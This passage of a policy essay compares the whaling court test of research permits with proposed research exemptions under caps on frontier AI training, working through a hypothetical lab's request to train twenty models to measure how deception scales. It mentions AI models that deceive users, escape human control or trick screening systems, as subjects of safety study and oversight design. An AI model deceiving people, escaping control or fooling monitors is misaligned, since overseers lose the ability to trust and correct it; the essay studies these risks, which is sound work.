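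Kitakado, one of Japan's scientists, had earlier tested how imprecise ages would affect the population model. Estimates of new recruits were hardly better with errors like those of the humpback method than with no ages. This is the strongest evidence for ear plugs in the exchange. Critics on the Committee answered that nobody had checked ear plugs against minke whales of known age either. Defenders cited studies of fin whales, and of animals with known histories, which indicated that the layers form once a year.

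Another trial was relevant to the dispute between Gales and Walløe about pregnancy. The researchers began measuring progesterone, a hormone, in blubber from 230 females killed in the first season, 157 of them pregnant. Comparing the hormone levels with the reproductive state found in each carcass would show whether a biopsy could reveal that state. They were also improving how they attached satellite tags. They promised final results from the hormone, DNA, biopsy and tagging studies for 2018.

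Japan could start the DNA trial with tissue and ear plugs it already had, so the first test of whether determining whales' ages required further killing could be done without taking more whales. This supports the panel's view that the scientists could have done this work before the ships sailed.

At the 2016 meeting, the Committee split again over whether Japan had shown the need for lethal sampling. Pastene and colleagues maintained that Japan had completed the essential work to a reasonable level before starting. They rated a few of the 29 recommendations as low priority and saw no real need to carry out another, which concerned the effect of the catches on the stocks.

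### Would it have passed the Court's test?

No court ruled on NEWREP-A. It would easily have met the first requirement, that the programme involve scientific research, as JARPA II did. It is less clear whether it would have met the second.

In Japan's favour, it had supplied nearly everything the judges had found missing. It explained the research period, the size of the change and the need for ear plugs, and it said where it could not calculate a sample size. It reviewed the non-lethal alternatives and provided for a smaller catch if one of them worked. The Court does not require the best possible design, and it does not reject a design merely because competent scientists disagree about it. Judge Keith, who had looked for coherent scientific reasoning behind the main choices, would have found much of it in NEWREP-A.

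X-Ray Mag's *Japan's plan to revive its outlawed whaling hits a snag* (2015) quotes a critical submission to the panel from Australia's scientists, led by Bill de la Mare, which called the non-lethal elements "subsidiary to the primary goal of lethal sampling". They may have been right about where the effort and money went, but the Court asked whether the killing suited the programme's objectives. A programme does not fail that test merely by spending more on lethal sampling than on non-lethal methods.

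The timing of NEWREP-A would have been more damaging to Japan's case, because the judges had held it against Japan that it launched JARPA II before the review of JARPA. In 2015 Japan again started before the reviewers had the information they needed, although the expert panel had said that a pause would do little harm. Japan had a stronger defence this time, since it had at least responded to the panel point by point, and giving due regard to a recommendation does not mean following it.

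The sample size was the part of the plan most open to criticism. If the working group was right that 333 whales were too few, Japan had the same problem as with its fifty fin whales, though a much less severe one. It could accept a lower chance of success, look for a larger change or kill more whales, and it needed to say which. Japan's scientists said they considered the lower chance acceptable.

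The plan's lack of a connection to management is harder to fix. Its stated objective was to improve the information used to set catch limits, but Japan justified the number of whales it planned to kill by the need for a measurement that, according to its own model's results, barely affected the estimate of one of the main quantities it was studying. A court that required only reasons would probably have accepted the plan, but the 2014 judgment required a design that was reasonable "in relation to achieving its stated objectives", and Japan could have lost again under that test.

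### What limited enforcement

Japan did not violate the Court's order by issuing permits for NEWREP-A, because the order covered only JARPA II.

The International Whaling Commission tried to apply the Court's reasoning in its *Resolution on Whaling under Special Permit* (Resolution 2014-5), which acknowledges that the judgment binds only the parties but calls it a "highly authoritative guide" to Article VIII. The resolution instructed the Scientific Committee to assess whether every programme's design, implementation and sample sizes were reasonable for its objectives. It went further than the Court by also requiring the Committee to consider whether data from dead whales would improve conservation and management. It asked governments to issue no new permits until the Commission had considered the Committee's advice. Because the Commission meets every two years, that would have meant waiting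 until 2016.

Environmental Law Reporter's *Japan Rejects International Whaling Commission Resolution* (2014) records a vote of 35 to 20 for the non-binding resolution. Japan voted against it and issued its permits in 2015. The International Whaling Commission's *Special permit whaling expert panel review* states that individual governments are responsible for research permits.

In October 2015, Japan prevented other states from using its general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction to sue over NEWREP-A. The Court can hear a case only if both states have consented, and Australia had relied on such declarations by both countries. Japan replaced its declaration with one that excludes disputes about research on living marine resources, or about their conservation, management or exploitation. States may do this, and the change did not affect the 2014 judgment. Other procedures exist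 under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, but no government used them against the programme.

According to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, a majority of the members attending the International Whaling Commission's 2016 meeting concluded that NEWREP-A was not "for purposes of scientific research" and asked Japan to stop the killing. The Commission also adopted Resolution 2016-2, which set up a standing working group to help it consider the Scientific Committee's reviews. In the preamble, the Commission stresses that governments should receive its recommendations in time to consider them before issuing permits. In 2015, Japan had issued permits before the Commission could discuss them. The resolution addressed this timing problem, but a government could still reject the Commission's advice.

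In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the Whaling Convention, and the withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019. That decision ended NEWREP-A after four of its twelve seasons, before the mid-term review. The Scientific Committee never reviewed the programme's results, so nobody can say how it would have done on scientific output. The planners had also chosen the sample to reveal a trend over twelve years, and four seasons were far too few for that.

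Once Japan had left the treaty, it could no longer rely on Article VIII to kill whales in the Antarctic. NEWREP-A had also lost much of its stated use, because the Institute of Cetacean Research had always described it as preparation for commercial whaling on Antarctic minke whales, and no such whaling was in prospect. These reasons may explain why Japan stopped killing whales there as soon as it allowed commercial whaling at home, though the timing also suggests that the research had been a pretext.

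Japan resumed commercial whaling in July 2019, in its own territorial waters and exclusive economic zone. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Report from the external Panel requested to review the proposal* concerns catch limits for fin whales in the western North Pacific. The government has since added fin whales to the species its whalers may hunt. In the Antarctic, Japanese scientists moved to a survey programme, JASS-A, in 2019/20. They count whales, photograph them and take biopsies without killing any.

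## Research exemptions in proposed limits on frontier AI

Several researchers have proposed treaties that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. During training, computers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, take enormous amounts of computation to train. A limit on computation resembles a catch limit on whales because officials can count what they are limiting and researchers are likely to ask for an exemption.

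Many of the exemption requests would come from safety researchers, who study how AI systems might deceive people, pursue the wrong goals or escape human control, and how to prevent this. Somebody would have to distinguish real safety research from capability research, which aims to build more powerful models.

### Why safety research would have to continue

Governments could ban both kinds of research, but they might never learn when it was safe to lift the ban. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists progress in safety research among the possible conditions for raising a compute cap. Such research includes work on alignment, which aims to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, and interpretability, which aims to explain what happens inside those systems.

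Japan likewise defended its research whaling as a way to gather the science needed to lift the moratorium. Finke expects companies with money at stake would work hard to satisfy whatever condition the signatories set, "irrespective of the intent behind it". That is a reason to check their research carefully, but not to assume it is a sham.

Some safety research needs strong models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect far harder alignment problems to appear only in advanced systems. If they are right, a method's success on a small model may be weak evidence that it will work on a large one.

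A single experiment can also make a model both safer and more capable. A model trained to notice and report its own mistakes will mislead people less often, and it will probably also finish longer tasks, because it can correct errors along the way. An older example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the technique in the 2010s to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. Companies later used it to turn language models into popular chatbots.

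The hardest case is the use of AI to do the safety research itself, which has been a goal of teams at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work. They argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the alignment problem quickly, while stronger ones would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to build. A company could use the same reasoning to request an exemption for a model above the cap, on the grounds that weaker models cannot do the safety research. Such a model would probably be good at capability research too.

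### Telling the two kinds of work apart

Reviewers would find it hard to sort projects in advance. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the downstream effects of research are "inherently difficult" to predict.

The size of an experiment is a poor guide to whether it will improve AI training. Scher cites a 2025 analysis in which Peter Barnett found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had needed little computing power to develop. Many other ideas do well in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones, and the benefit of several important innovations depends on the scale of training. So a small safety study could produce a powerful training method without anyone noticing at the time, or could seem to have produced one when it had not.

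This matters less for a cap on large training runs than for a ban on types of research. If an idea has to work at scale before it advances the frontier, anyone who wants to use it will eventually need a large run, which the cap covers.

Some projects are easier to classify. Pistillo's legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026) gives two examples of research that usually does not aim to improve capabilities. They are interpretability and the study of "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to show a dangerous flaw, such as deception, so that they can examine it under controlled conditions. These are judgements about typical projects, not measurements of how often safety research has made models more capable. An interpretability team that finds out why a model fails at arithmetic, for example, may also learn how to fix it.

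### The draft agreement on superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley published a full draft of a treaty to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition of member states. No government has adopted the draft, and its drafters acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

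The draft counts the arithmetic operations that developers use in training:

| Type of training | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Any | From 10²² up to the applicable cap | Advance report, inspectors' approval, approved techniques only |
| New models | Above 10²⁴ | Banned, unless the treaty's technical body makes an exception |
| Further training of existing models | Above 10²³ | Banned |

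Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The cap for new models is low. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the cap.

People could keep using existing models, so safety researchers would still have strong ones to test and analyze. They could not train new models at that scale or heavily retrain old ones. Scher and colleagues accepted this continued use partly because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. But by June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any such agreement took effect. Reviewers would then have to consider what people use existing models for as well as what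 they train.

The draft contains no general exemption for safety research. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for "safety evaluations", medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that its Director-General considers safe, even for training above the cap of 10²⁴ operations. The United States and China could each veto an exception. The draft does not set out what an applicant would have to prove. For training between 10²² operations and the cap, developers would submit all their code and data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

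Under the draft, a government could not exempt its own researchers, whereas the whaling convention lets each government issue its own research permits.

The draft's rules on research, like the whaling convention's, are by coincidence in Article VIII. They restrict only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification of the treaty. This includes research on more efficient AI chips, and on training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities or dramatically cut the computation needed. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, is unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities.

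The proposed ban therefore depends on the subject and effect of the research, regardless of the researcher's purpose. It would cover an alignment researcher's method that happened to cut the cost of training tenfold, but not a medical tool that a company designed purely for profit. Nobody has to establish a motive, which avoids one of the difficulties in the whaling case. But someone has to predict the effect, and the article and its commentary are inconsistent about how large it must be. The article uses the words "significantly" and "dramatically", whereas according to the commentary the ban would need to cover all research that "might" make AI more capable or cheaper to train.

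Research Controls, a division of the technical body, would have a representative from each member state and would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring. Nobody could do prohibited work, and governments could not help others do it by funding, teaching or publishing it. The division would also answer researchers' questions about the boundaries and could propose moving them. In an emergency, the Director-General could move a boundary at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it.

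Suppose a team invents an alignment technique that makes models less likely to deceive people. If the technique is not restricted, the team can test it freely below 10²² operations. Above that level, developers may use only techniques on an approved list, which would not yet include the new one. The technical body would have to decide whether the technique raises capabilities before the team could run the larger experiment that might show whether it does.

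Under the draft, unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so a developer could not defend it afterwards as safety research. Disputes between governments would go to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, and the draft's article on disputes mentions no court. Because the Council acts by consensus, either country could presumably block a finding against itself.

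### Reviewing research plans in advance

Scher examines how governments could check that others were obeying research restrictions, but leaves open which research they should restrict. The paper lists 28 possible mechanisms, from whistleblower protection to auditors who work full-time inside AI companies, much as American regulators station inspectors at nuclear power plants.

The most relevant proposal here is advance registration. Organisations whose legitimate work is close to the forbidden kind would submit their research plans to an international authority, which would check whether each plan stayed within the rules. Hospitals and drug companies already go through similar reviews before they experiment on people. Organisations registering their research might also have to submit their results before publishing them.

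Scher thinks registration would mainly prevent researchers from breaking the rules by accident. It would also leave them with fewer excuses, since if they were caught doing forbidden research, either the authority had approved the work by mistake or they had avoided the process. A registered plan would also show reviewers what the researchers had intended and why. In the whaling case, Japan could not produce such a record for most of its sample sizes.

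Even with registration, the authority would be judging a plan by its likely effects, which both it and the researchers would have to guess. Testing finished models for unexplained improvements could catch some mistakes later. But researchers cannot yet reliably predict how much a given change in training will improve a model, so Scher treats a surprising test result only as a reason to investigate. The paper also warns that badly applied restrictions could damage research that nobody meant to forbid.

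### The European Union's exemption

The European Union already has a research exemption in force under its AI Act of 2024. The Act requires suppliers of certain AI systems and models to manage risks, document their work and meet other standards, but it does not cap training. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

The word "sole" makes this exemption narrower than the one for whaling, which allows a government to have motives besides research. Pistillo reads the AI Act's exemption as excluding any model that its developer also uses for something else. A separate provision, Article 2(8), covers research aimed at a product, but only until the product goes on the market or into use.

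Nobody issues a permit under either provision. Developers judge for themselves whether they qualify, and those who wrongly decide that they do risk fines that can reach tens of millions of euros. A developer would have to show that it built the system and put it to use solely for research.

The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo takes two criteria, scale and purpose, from the EU's law on chemicals. Under that law, scientific research means work in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while developing a product or improving its manufacture falls into a different category. If these criteria were applied to AI, small laboratory studies would count as scientific research, but work to improve capabilities, products or the training process would not. A company would therefore find it hard to claim the exemption for a model it had built to automate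 its own AI development.

The analogy is helpful but incomplete, because the AI Act has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit. The tests of purpose and scale can also conflict. If a company trained a very large model only to study deception, the model would qualify by purpose but perhaps not by scale, and the chemicals law does not seem to include a rule for which test should take priority.

Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, also read the exemption as narrow, but they worry about its effect on ordinary researchers. They argue that the exemption covers using a system in-house or giving it directly to a research partner, but not publishing it. AI researchers routinely publish their models online so that others can check and build on the work, and under the Act even a free download may count as placing a product on the market. A safety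 team that published a model organism could therefore lose the exemption. In the whaling case, by contrast, the Court counted Japan's thin publication record against it.

Others read the Act as exempting more research. Wernick and Meding quote the European Commission as saying that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. They also cite a legal scholar, Mantelero, who thinks it largely does not apply to research. A defender of this reading could add that EU law protects the freedom of science and that a scientist who shares a model for free is not acting commercially. Wernick and Meding answer that the Act also places duties on public bodies, so "commercial" must have a wide meaning.

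The wording gives them a reasonable case, although they concede that regulators are unlikely to make universities a priority. They also note that no case law settles the matter. In late 2025 the Commission, thinking mainly of medical AI, recognised that researchers need guidelines on both exemptions.

### A company's own rule

Companies can also limit training voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed training its next model. The delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of training. It will last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage of Amodei's essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay is mainly meant to give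 Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the delay depends on the scale of the research. Amodei's essay also describes an experiment in which the delay depends on purpose. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capability research, though safety researchers could presumably start sooner. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, one reader noted that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety, so the company already sorts its staff into these categories.

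Anthropic decides for itself what counts as capability research. It has some incentive to be lenient in doubtful cases, since Amodei describes even six weeks as a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a mistake in applying the 14-day rule would give capability researchers at most a two-week head start, so a rough distinction may be good enough. Scher thinks penalties for forbidden research under a treaty like the draft agreement could include prison, so researchers would need to know much more precisely what was forbidden.

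## Applying the test to claimed AI safety research

None of these rules includes the Court's test of whether a research programme's design suits its stated objectives. People who write about limits on AI also seem to have overlooked the whaling case. Finke looks for precedents in treaties on arms, the climate and the ozone layer, while *Restricting dangerous research* reviews past limits on cryptographic, nuclear, chemical and biological research. The application below is therefore original reasoning, and no court or regulator has tried it.

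Two proposals from November 2026 would limit how much computing power AI companies use to make their models more capable, without judging the purpose of the work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count any computing that makes models more capable toward the limit, even if it also serves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They would consider dropping their exclusion for narrow safety work if it made the definition too hard to apply.

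Under broad definitions like these, a company has little to gain from relabelling its work. If a safety project is misclassified as capability research, the company could still carry it out using part of its allowance for capability research. An absolute cap leaves no such allowance, so the same mistake would stop the project, which makes a test of purpose more useful under a cap of that kind.

### A request for twenty models

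Suppose a treaty caps the computation anyone may use to train a model, and call the capped amount one unit. A laboratory asks to train twenty models above the cap, four each at 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 units, to study how deceptive behaviour changes with scale. It will count how often each model deceives the user in response to test prompts designed to elicit deception. The laboratory suspects that the deception rate rises from 3 per cent in the smallest models to 5 per cent in the largest, and it wants a 90 per cent chance of detecting such a rise.

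This is scientific research by the Court's undemanding standard, since trained staff would collect and analyse data systematically to answer a real question. Whether the training is "for purposes of" that research depends on its design and implementation. The Court's seven elements translate fairly directly:

| Element in the whaling case | Question for the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Use of lethal methods | Could existing models, or new ones within the cap, answer the question? |
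| Scale of the killing | Why twenty models, and why go up to 32 times the cap? |
| Choice of sample size | How did the laboratory calculate the number? |
| Targets compared with catches | Do the computing records match the plan? |
| Time frame | When does the training end, and what happens to the models? |
| Scientific output | What has anyone learned about deception? |
| Co-ordination | Who else will study these models, or already has similar ones? |

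### Existing and smaller models

Training a model above the cap corresponds to killing whales, so the laboratory first has to explain why it needs to train one. This is harder to explain if the cap is low. Dozens of existing models exceed the low cap in the draft agreement on superintelligence, and the laboratory could start testing those for deception immediately. If governments instead set the cap at the size of the largest existing model, there would be no larger model to test.

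The laboratory could object that existing models differ in training data and methods as well as size, so a difference in deception might have nothing to do with scale. That is a good reason to train a matched series in which only size varies, but it does not explain why the series has to be above the cap. Twenty models at 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1 unit would span the same number of doublings and, if deception rises steadily with each doubling, would show the rise equally well. They would use 7.75 units of computation in total, compared with 248 for the series the laboratory wants.

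The case for large models therefore depends on the possibility that something changes above the cap. Scher and colleagues expect such changes in alignment problems generally, and a series of small models cannot rule them out. The Court would expect the laboratory's plan to discuss the smaller series and give reasons for doubting that its results would apply to larger models, but would not require the laboratory to try every alternative first. A plan that never mentioned smaller models would have the same gap as the JARPA II plan, which asserted the need for lethal methods without analysing the alternatives.

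### More prompts or more models

The laboratory has to choose two numbers, and it could easily use the calculation for one to justify the other. To tell a failure rate of 5 per cent from one of 3 per cent, with 90 per cent power and a two-sided 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, it needs about this many independent test prompts for each model:

(1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.05 − 0.03)² ≈ 2,010

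This justifies more testing but gives no reason to train another model, which would take far more computation. A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion operations for each token, or word fragment. Running 2,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each therefore takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a millionth of the draft agreement's cap of 10²⁴.

If the laboratory writes 200 scenarios and words each one ten ways, the 2,000 prompts are not independent, because a model that fails one version of a scenario will probably fail several others. With a correlation of 0.3 between versions, they would carry only as much information as about 540 independent prompts, and the laboratory would need about 7,400 such prompts to match 2,000 independent ones. Writing and running the extra prompts would still cost far less than a training run.

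A better reason to train extra models is that training is partly random. Two models of the same size, trained on the same data in a different order, may deceive people at different rates. Testing one model more thoroughly cannot reveal this variation. The laboratory can estimate it by training pairs of small models within the cap, although larger models might vary more or less than small ones.

Suppose these pilot models vary with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. Testing each model on 2,000 prompts adds a chance error of about 0.44 points. The variances add, so the total variance is 0.9² + 0.44² ≈ 1.0.

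The formula for detecting a trend in whale pregnancies works here too, with doublings in size instead of years. A rise from 3 to 5 per cent over four doublings is half a point per doubling. The five sizes lie 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 doublings from the middle one, so their average squared distance from it is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) ÷ 5 = 2. The total number of models is then:

(1.96 + 1.28)² × 1.0 ÷ (0.5² × 2) ≈ 21

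Twenty models give a power of about 88 per cent, slightly below the target. The laboratory should say so in one sentence of the plan. Even unlimited testing would reduce the number of models needed only to 17, because the variation between runs would remain.

### Other ways to spend the computation

The laboratory now has a reason for asking for twenty models, which is more than Japan had for most of its sample sizes. But the International Court of Justice also expected a comparison with much smaller samples. The laboratory has several alternatives to consider:

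| Design | Models | Units of computation | What it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at each of five sizes above the cap | 20 | 248 | A trend above the cap, and perhaps a bend in it |
| Five at 2 units and five at 32 | 10 | 170 | A steady trend above the cap |
| Four at each of five sizes up to the cap | 20 | 7.75 | A trend up to the cap |
| Eighty up to the cap, then four at 2 units | 84 | 39 | Whether the trend continues just above the cap |

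The ten-model design would detect a steady rise just as well as the laboratory's design, because the smallest and largest models provide the most information about a slope. It would not reveal whether deception rises gradually or jumps at some size in between. It also calls for five of the largest models instead of four, so using fewer models is not necessarily safer. The four largest models account for 128 of the 248 units in the laboratory's plan, so reviewers should look at the models' sizes before the total.

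The last design seems the best place to start. Eighty small models would use 31 units in total, less than a single model at the largest size, and the laboratory could use them to predict the failure rate of models that use 2 units each. If the variation between runs is the same at that size, testing four models would give a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting a two-point departure from the prediction. A result that matched the prediction would weaken the case for training models at 32 units, though it would not rule out problems in larger models.

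Under the objective-design test, the laboratory would have to explain why it preferred to use 248 units when 39 might show whether the larger experiment was worth doing. It would not have to choose the smaller design, because the Court did not require the best possible means.

The test's main loophole remains, which is that a laboratory can justify more models by choosing to look for a smaller effect. By the inverse-square rule, a laboratory that said it wanted to detect a rise of a quarter of a point per doubling could justify more than eighty models above the cap. An AI regulator, unlike the Court, could judge the objective itself and ask what anyone would do differently on learning that the rate rises so slowly. The panel that reviewed NEWREP-A asked Japan a similar question about the value of knowing whales' ages. Requiring an answer would hurt basic research, since its sponsors often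 cannot say in advance how the results will be used.

### Comparing the plan with the records

Data centres can record their work in much more detail than whaling ships can. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company would log the chips each job used, who ran it and, for research, the code and data. It might publish a summary every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 projects that it had classed as having no significant effect on capabilities. The company would pick these projects at random, with a higher chance for those that used more computation. An outside auditor would verify the summary.

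Suppose that 5 per cent of the computation in this class went to capability research. The chance that 30 random picks include some of it is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. If the share were 1 per cent, the chance would be about 26 per cent for one summary, but the company would face another check two weeks later. To detect the research, the auditor would also have to recognise the project from its description.

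Dean and Larsen argue that a determined cheat could defeat the basic version of their scheme, and that further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Six per cent of the laboratory's 248 units is about 15, enough to hide an extra model at eight times the cap. But one long training run is probably easier to spot than scattered small jobs, so the auditor should check the large runs individually.

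A gap between plan and records need not count against the laboratory. If the first few models show that the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points instead of 0.9, the total variance falls to about 0.44, and nine or ten models are enough. The laboratory should then revise the plan and stop early. Training all twenty because the permit allows it would repeat Japan's mistake of renewing its targets unchanged. To avoid stopping when the results happen to look favorable, the laboratory can base this decision on the variation between models of the same size, without looking at whether deception rises.

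### Deadlines, results and partners

A study with a fixed number of models has a natural end, unlike the monitoring of an ecosystem, so the laboratory has little excuse for an open-ended permit. But anyone with a copy of the weights can keep using a model or train it further after the study ends, so the permit should also require the laboratory to delete the weights or lock them away by a certain date. Locked storage may be preferable at first, because other researchers cannot repeat the tests on a deleted model.

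The number of papers would be a poor measure of the laboratory's output, as it was for JARPA II, and their subjects would be more informative. The laboratory will have done what it promised even if the study finds no trend, provided it reports this in full. But if most of the reports are about faster training, reviewers have reason to ask what the models were for.

Co-ordination probably matters more in AI safety research than it did in whaling, because many teams can test the same model at once without using it up. One matched series of models could spare several laboratories from training their own. A laboratory that ignored a suitable series elsewhere, or refused to let outsiders test its twenty models, would need a good explanation. Security might be one, but the laboratory could still let visiting researchers run tests on its own computers without handing over the weights.

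### A model worth selling

A model trained for a study of deception may also write good software, and the laboratory could sell access to it, as Japan sold the meat of the whales it killed. Under the Court's reasoning, the sale would not disqualify the programme, and the proceeds could pay for research. But the laboratory could not add models or make them larger to raise money.

The temptation is different, though, because a whaling fleet earns more by catching more whales, while a laboratory may need only one good model to sell, most likely the largest. Signs of a commercial purpose would therefore include a largest model whose size the laboratory hasn't explained, or months of extra training in skills unrelated to deception. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) raises a related worry about the EU's research exemption, quoting a warning that companies could claim to be running "in-the-wild" experiments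 when they are really developing or deploying a regulated system.

A regulator could go further than the Court and forbid the laboratory to deploy any model it trained under the exemption. This would remove much of the temptation to misuse the exemption and be easier to enforce than a rule about why the laboratory chose a particular size. But honest researchers would lose a source of income, and only rich companies and governments might then be able to afford large safety experiments.

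The ban would also leave the laboratory with everything it had learned about training large models. One response is to make it share that knowledge. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, would require companies to devote a minimum fraction of their computing power to safety research and publish the results and most of the code. A company that counted capability research toward this minimum would pay the full cost of work that its competitors could then use. Officials could check whether the company had published the work, which is easier than deciding whether it was really about safety.

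The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would keep their best production code out of experiments they had to publish, so the safety research might be less relevant to the models people use. Outside auditors could approve exceptions, but they would have to make sure the company still published any progress in capabilities.

### When one run is too many

The whaling case is least useful as a guide to accidents. If a whaling programme kills too many whales, the harm is limited to those whales and a later judgment can still protect the others, but no judgment could undo the harm if a dangerous model escaped human control. An AI safety research programme could therefore be fully proportionate to its objectives and still be too risky to allow.

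*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an AI laboratory in which part of the danger builds up with every month spent at a given level of capability, and another part comes from training a stronger AI system at all, however slowly. Reducing the number of runs may do little about the second part.

If each of the twenty runs independently carries a 0.1 per cent risk of disaster, the programme's total risk is about 2 per cent, and halving the number of runs halves it. But if the danger is that any model of 32 units would escape, the first of the four carries nearly all the risk, and cancelling the other three hardly reduces it.

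Reviewers would have to decide before the training starts and apply a separate risk ceiling that scientific merit could not override. The agreed rule that whaling research must not harm the stocks was a simple version of such a ceiling. The AI Futures Project proposes that several independent assessors, with the same access as a company's employees, estimate the risk in advance. It gives the example of a ceiling of about 1 per cent existential risk per company per month, which it contrasts with the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

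At a limit of 1 per cent a month, a ten-month programme could run a total risk of almost 10 per cent, which seems far too much for an optional experiment. The AI Futures Project based that limit on what the United States could achieve while trying to stay ahead of China, so a treaty that ended the race could set it much lower. Nobody can yet measure such risks well, and according to the proposal itself, companies would pressure the assessors to find their systems safe.

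The order of the runs matters too. The laboratory could train the models at 2 units first, test them, and move up a size only if the reviewers agree. *Article IV* of a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, would let the treaty's technical body obtain copies of a model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

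These precautions would burden honest researchers. If each model size took a month to train and another to test, the five steps would take ten months, whereas a laboratory with enough chips could otherwise train all the sizes at once. A university group might not have the staff to prepare a convincing risk assessment. Reviewers would also refuse some safe and useful experiments without anyone finding out which ones.

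### Secret plans and hazardous results

Japan's research plan was public, so anyone could check whether its numbers were consistent. An AI laboratory may have good reasons to keep its plan secret, because the plan might describe a training method that would help others build stronger models within the cap, or explain how to make a model deceptive.

Confidential reviewers could read such a plan. Under *Article IV*, the technical body would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. *Article IX* in If Anyone Builds It would place auditors inside some high-risk organisations and keep as much sensitive information as possible out of public view. Scher suggests that AI systems could screen a laboratory's code and report only what bears on compliance. Inspectors would then have to check that the screening took place every time and that nobody had tricked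 the AI system.

Secrecy would deprive honest researchers of outside criticism and of earlier decisions that show what the reviewers expect. The laboratory could reduce this harm by publishing the justification for its numbers. An outsider could check the request for twenty using the five sizes, the 0.9-point variation and the half-point trend, which reveal almost nothing about how the laboratory trains its models.

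Hazardous results are harder to deal with. Reviewers could count confidential reports as scientific output, so that a laboratory would not lose its exemption for withholding them from publication. But the AI Futures Project relies on publication to remove the laboratory's commercial advantage, which the laboratory would keep if the results stayed secret.

Its requirement to publish any progress in capabilities suits a national rule under which companies continue to advance at a slower pace. Under a treaty meant to stop such progress, publishing a better training method would spread exactly what the treaty restricts. The reviewers would instead have to forbid the laboratory from using the method, which would be hard to enforce because its researchers cannot forget what they know. Without publication, those researchers would also give up public credit, on which scientific careers depend, and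 other scientists would be less likely to catch their mistakes.

### Research without a sample size

Some safety research starts without a definite question. A researcher who searches a model's internal workings for unexpected signs of deception cannot calculate how many models to examine. NEWREP-A's planners had the same difficulty calculating sample sizes for their ecosystem models. The Court did not demand a precise hypothesis from Japan, but its attention to sample sizes would put exploratory work at a disadvantage.

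A fixed allowance of computation would suit exploratory work better than a sample size. The AI Futures Project would start the required share of safety research at a level such as 5 per cent, which would be acceptable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. Exploratory work above the cap could be limited in the same way. Five per cent of the laboratory's 248 units is 12.4, enough for six models at 2 units each but not for one at 16. Much of the remaining work could use existing models or those trained for other approved studies.

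If the exploration produced a definite question, the laboratory could apply for a larger study with a calculated sample. But a researcher who noticed something strange in the largest permitted model would have to stop and fill in forms. A system that rewards precise-looking plans would also tempt some researchers to invent a hypothesis and a sample size at the outset to get a larger permit.

### Permits that expire

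The whaling case took 46 months from filing to judgment. In the scenario that Gan uses, an AI laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, so it would grow about 200-fold during such a case. At full speed, progress from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts takes only 18 months in the same scenario. A judgment on the laboratory's twenty models could arrive long after those models no longer mattered.

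Permits would need to be short, and reviewers would need to decide on applications quickly. The laboratory might receive permission for one size at a time, with each permit expiring after a few months unless the results justified the next step. Finke notes that a fixed time limit on an AI agreement is easy to verify, but that companies could spend the time before a known expiry preparing to expand. The laboratory might also hurry to use its remaining runs before a permit expired. Reviewers could discourage this by promising not to hold unused runs against a later application.

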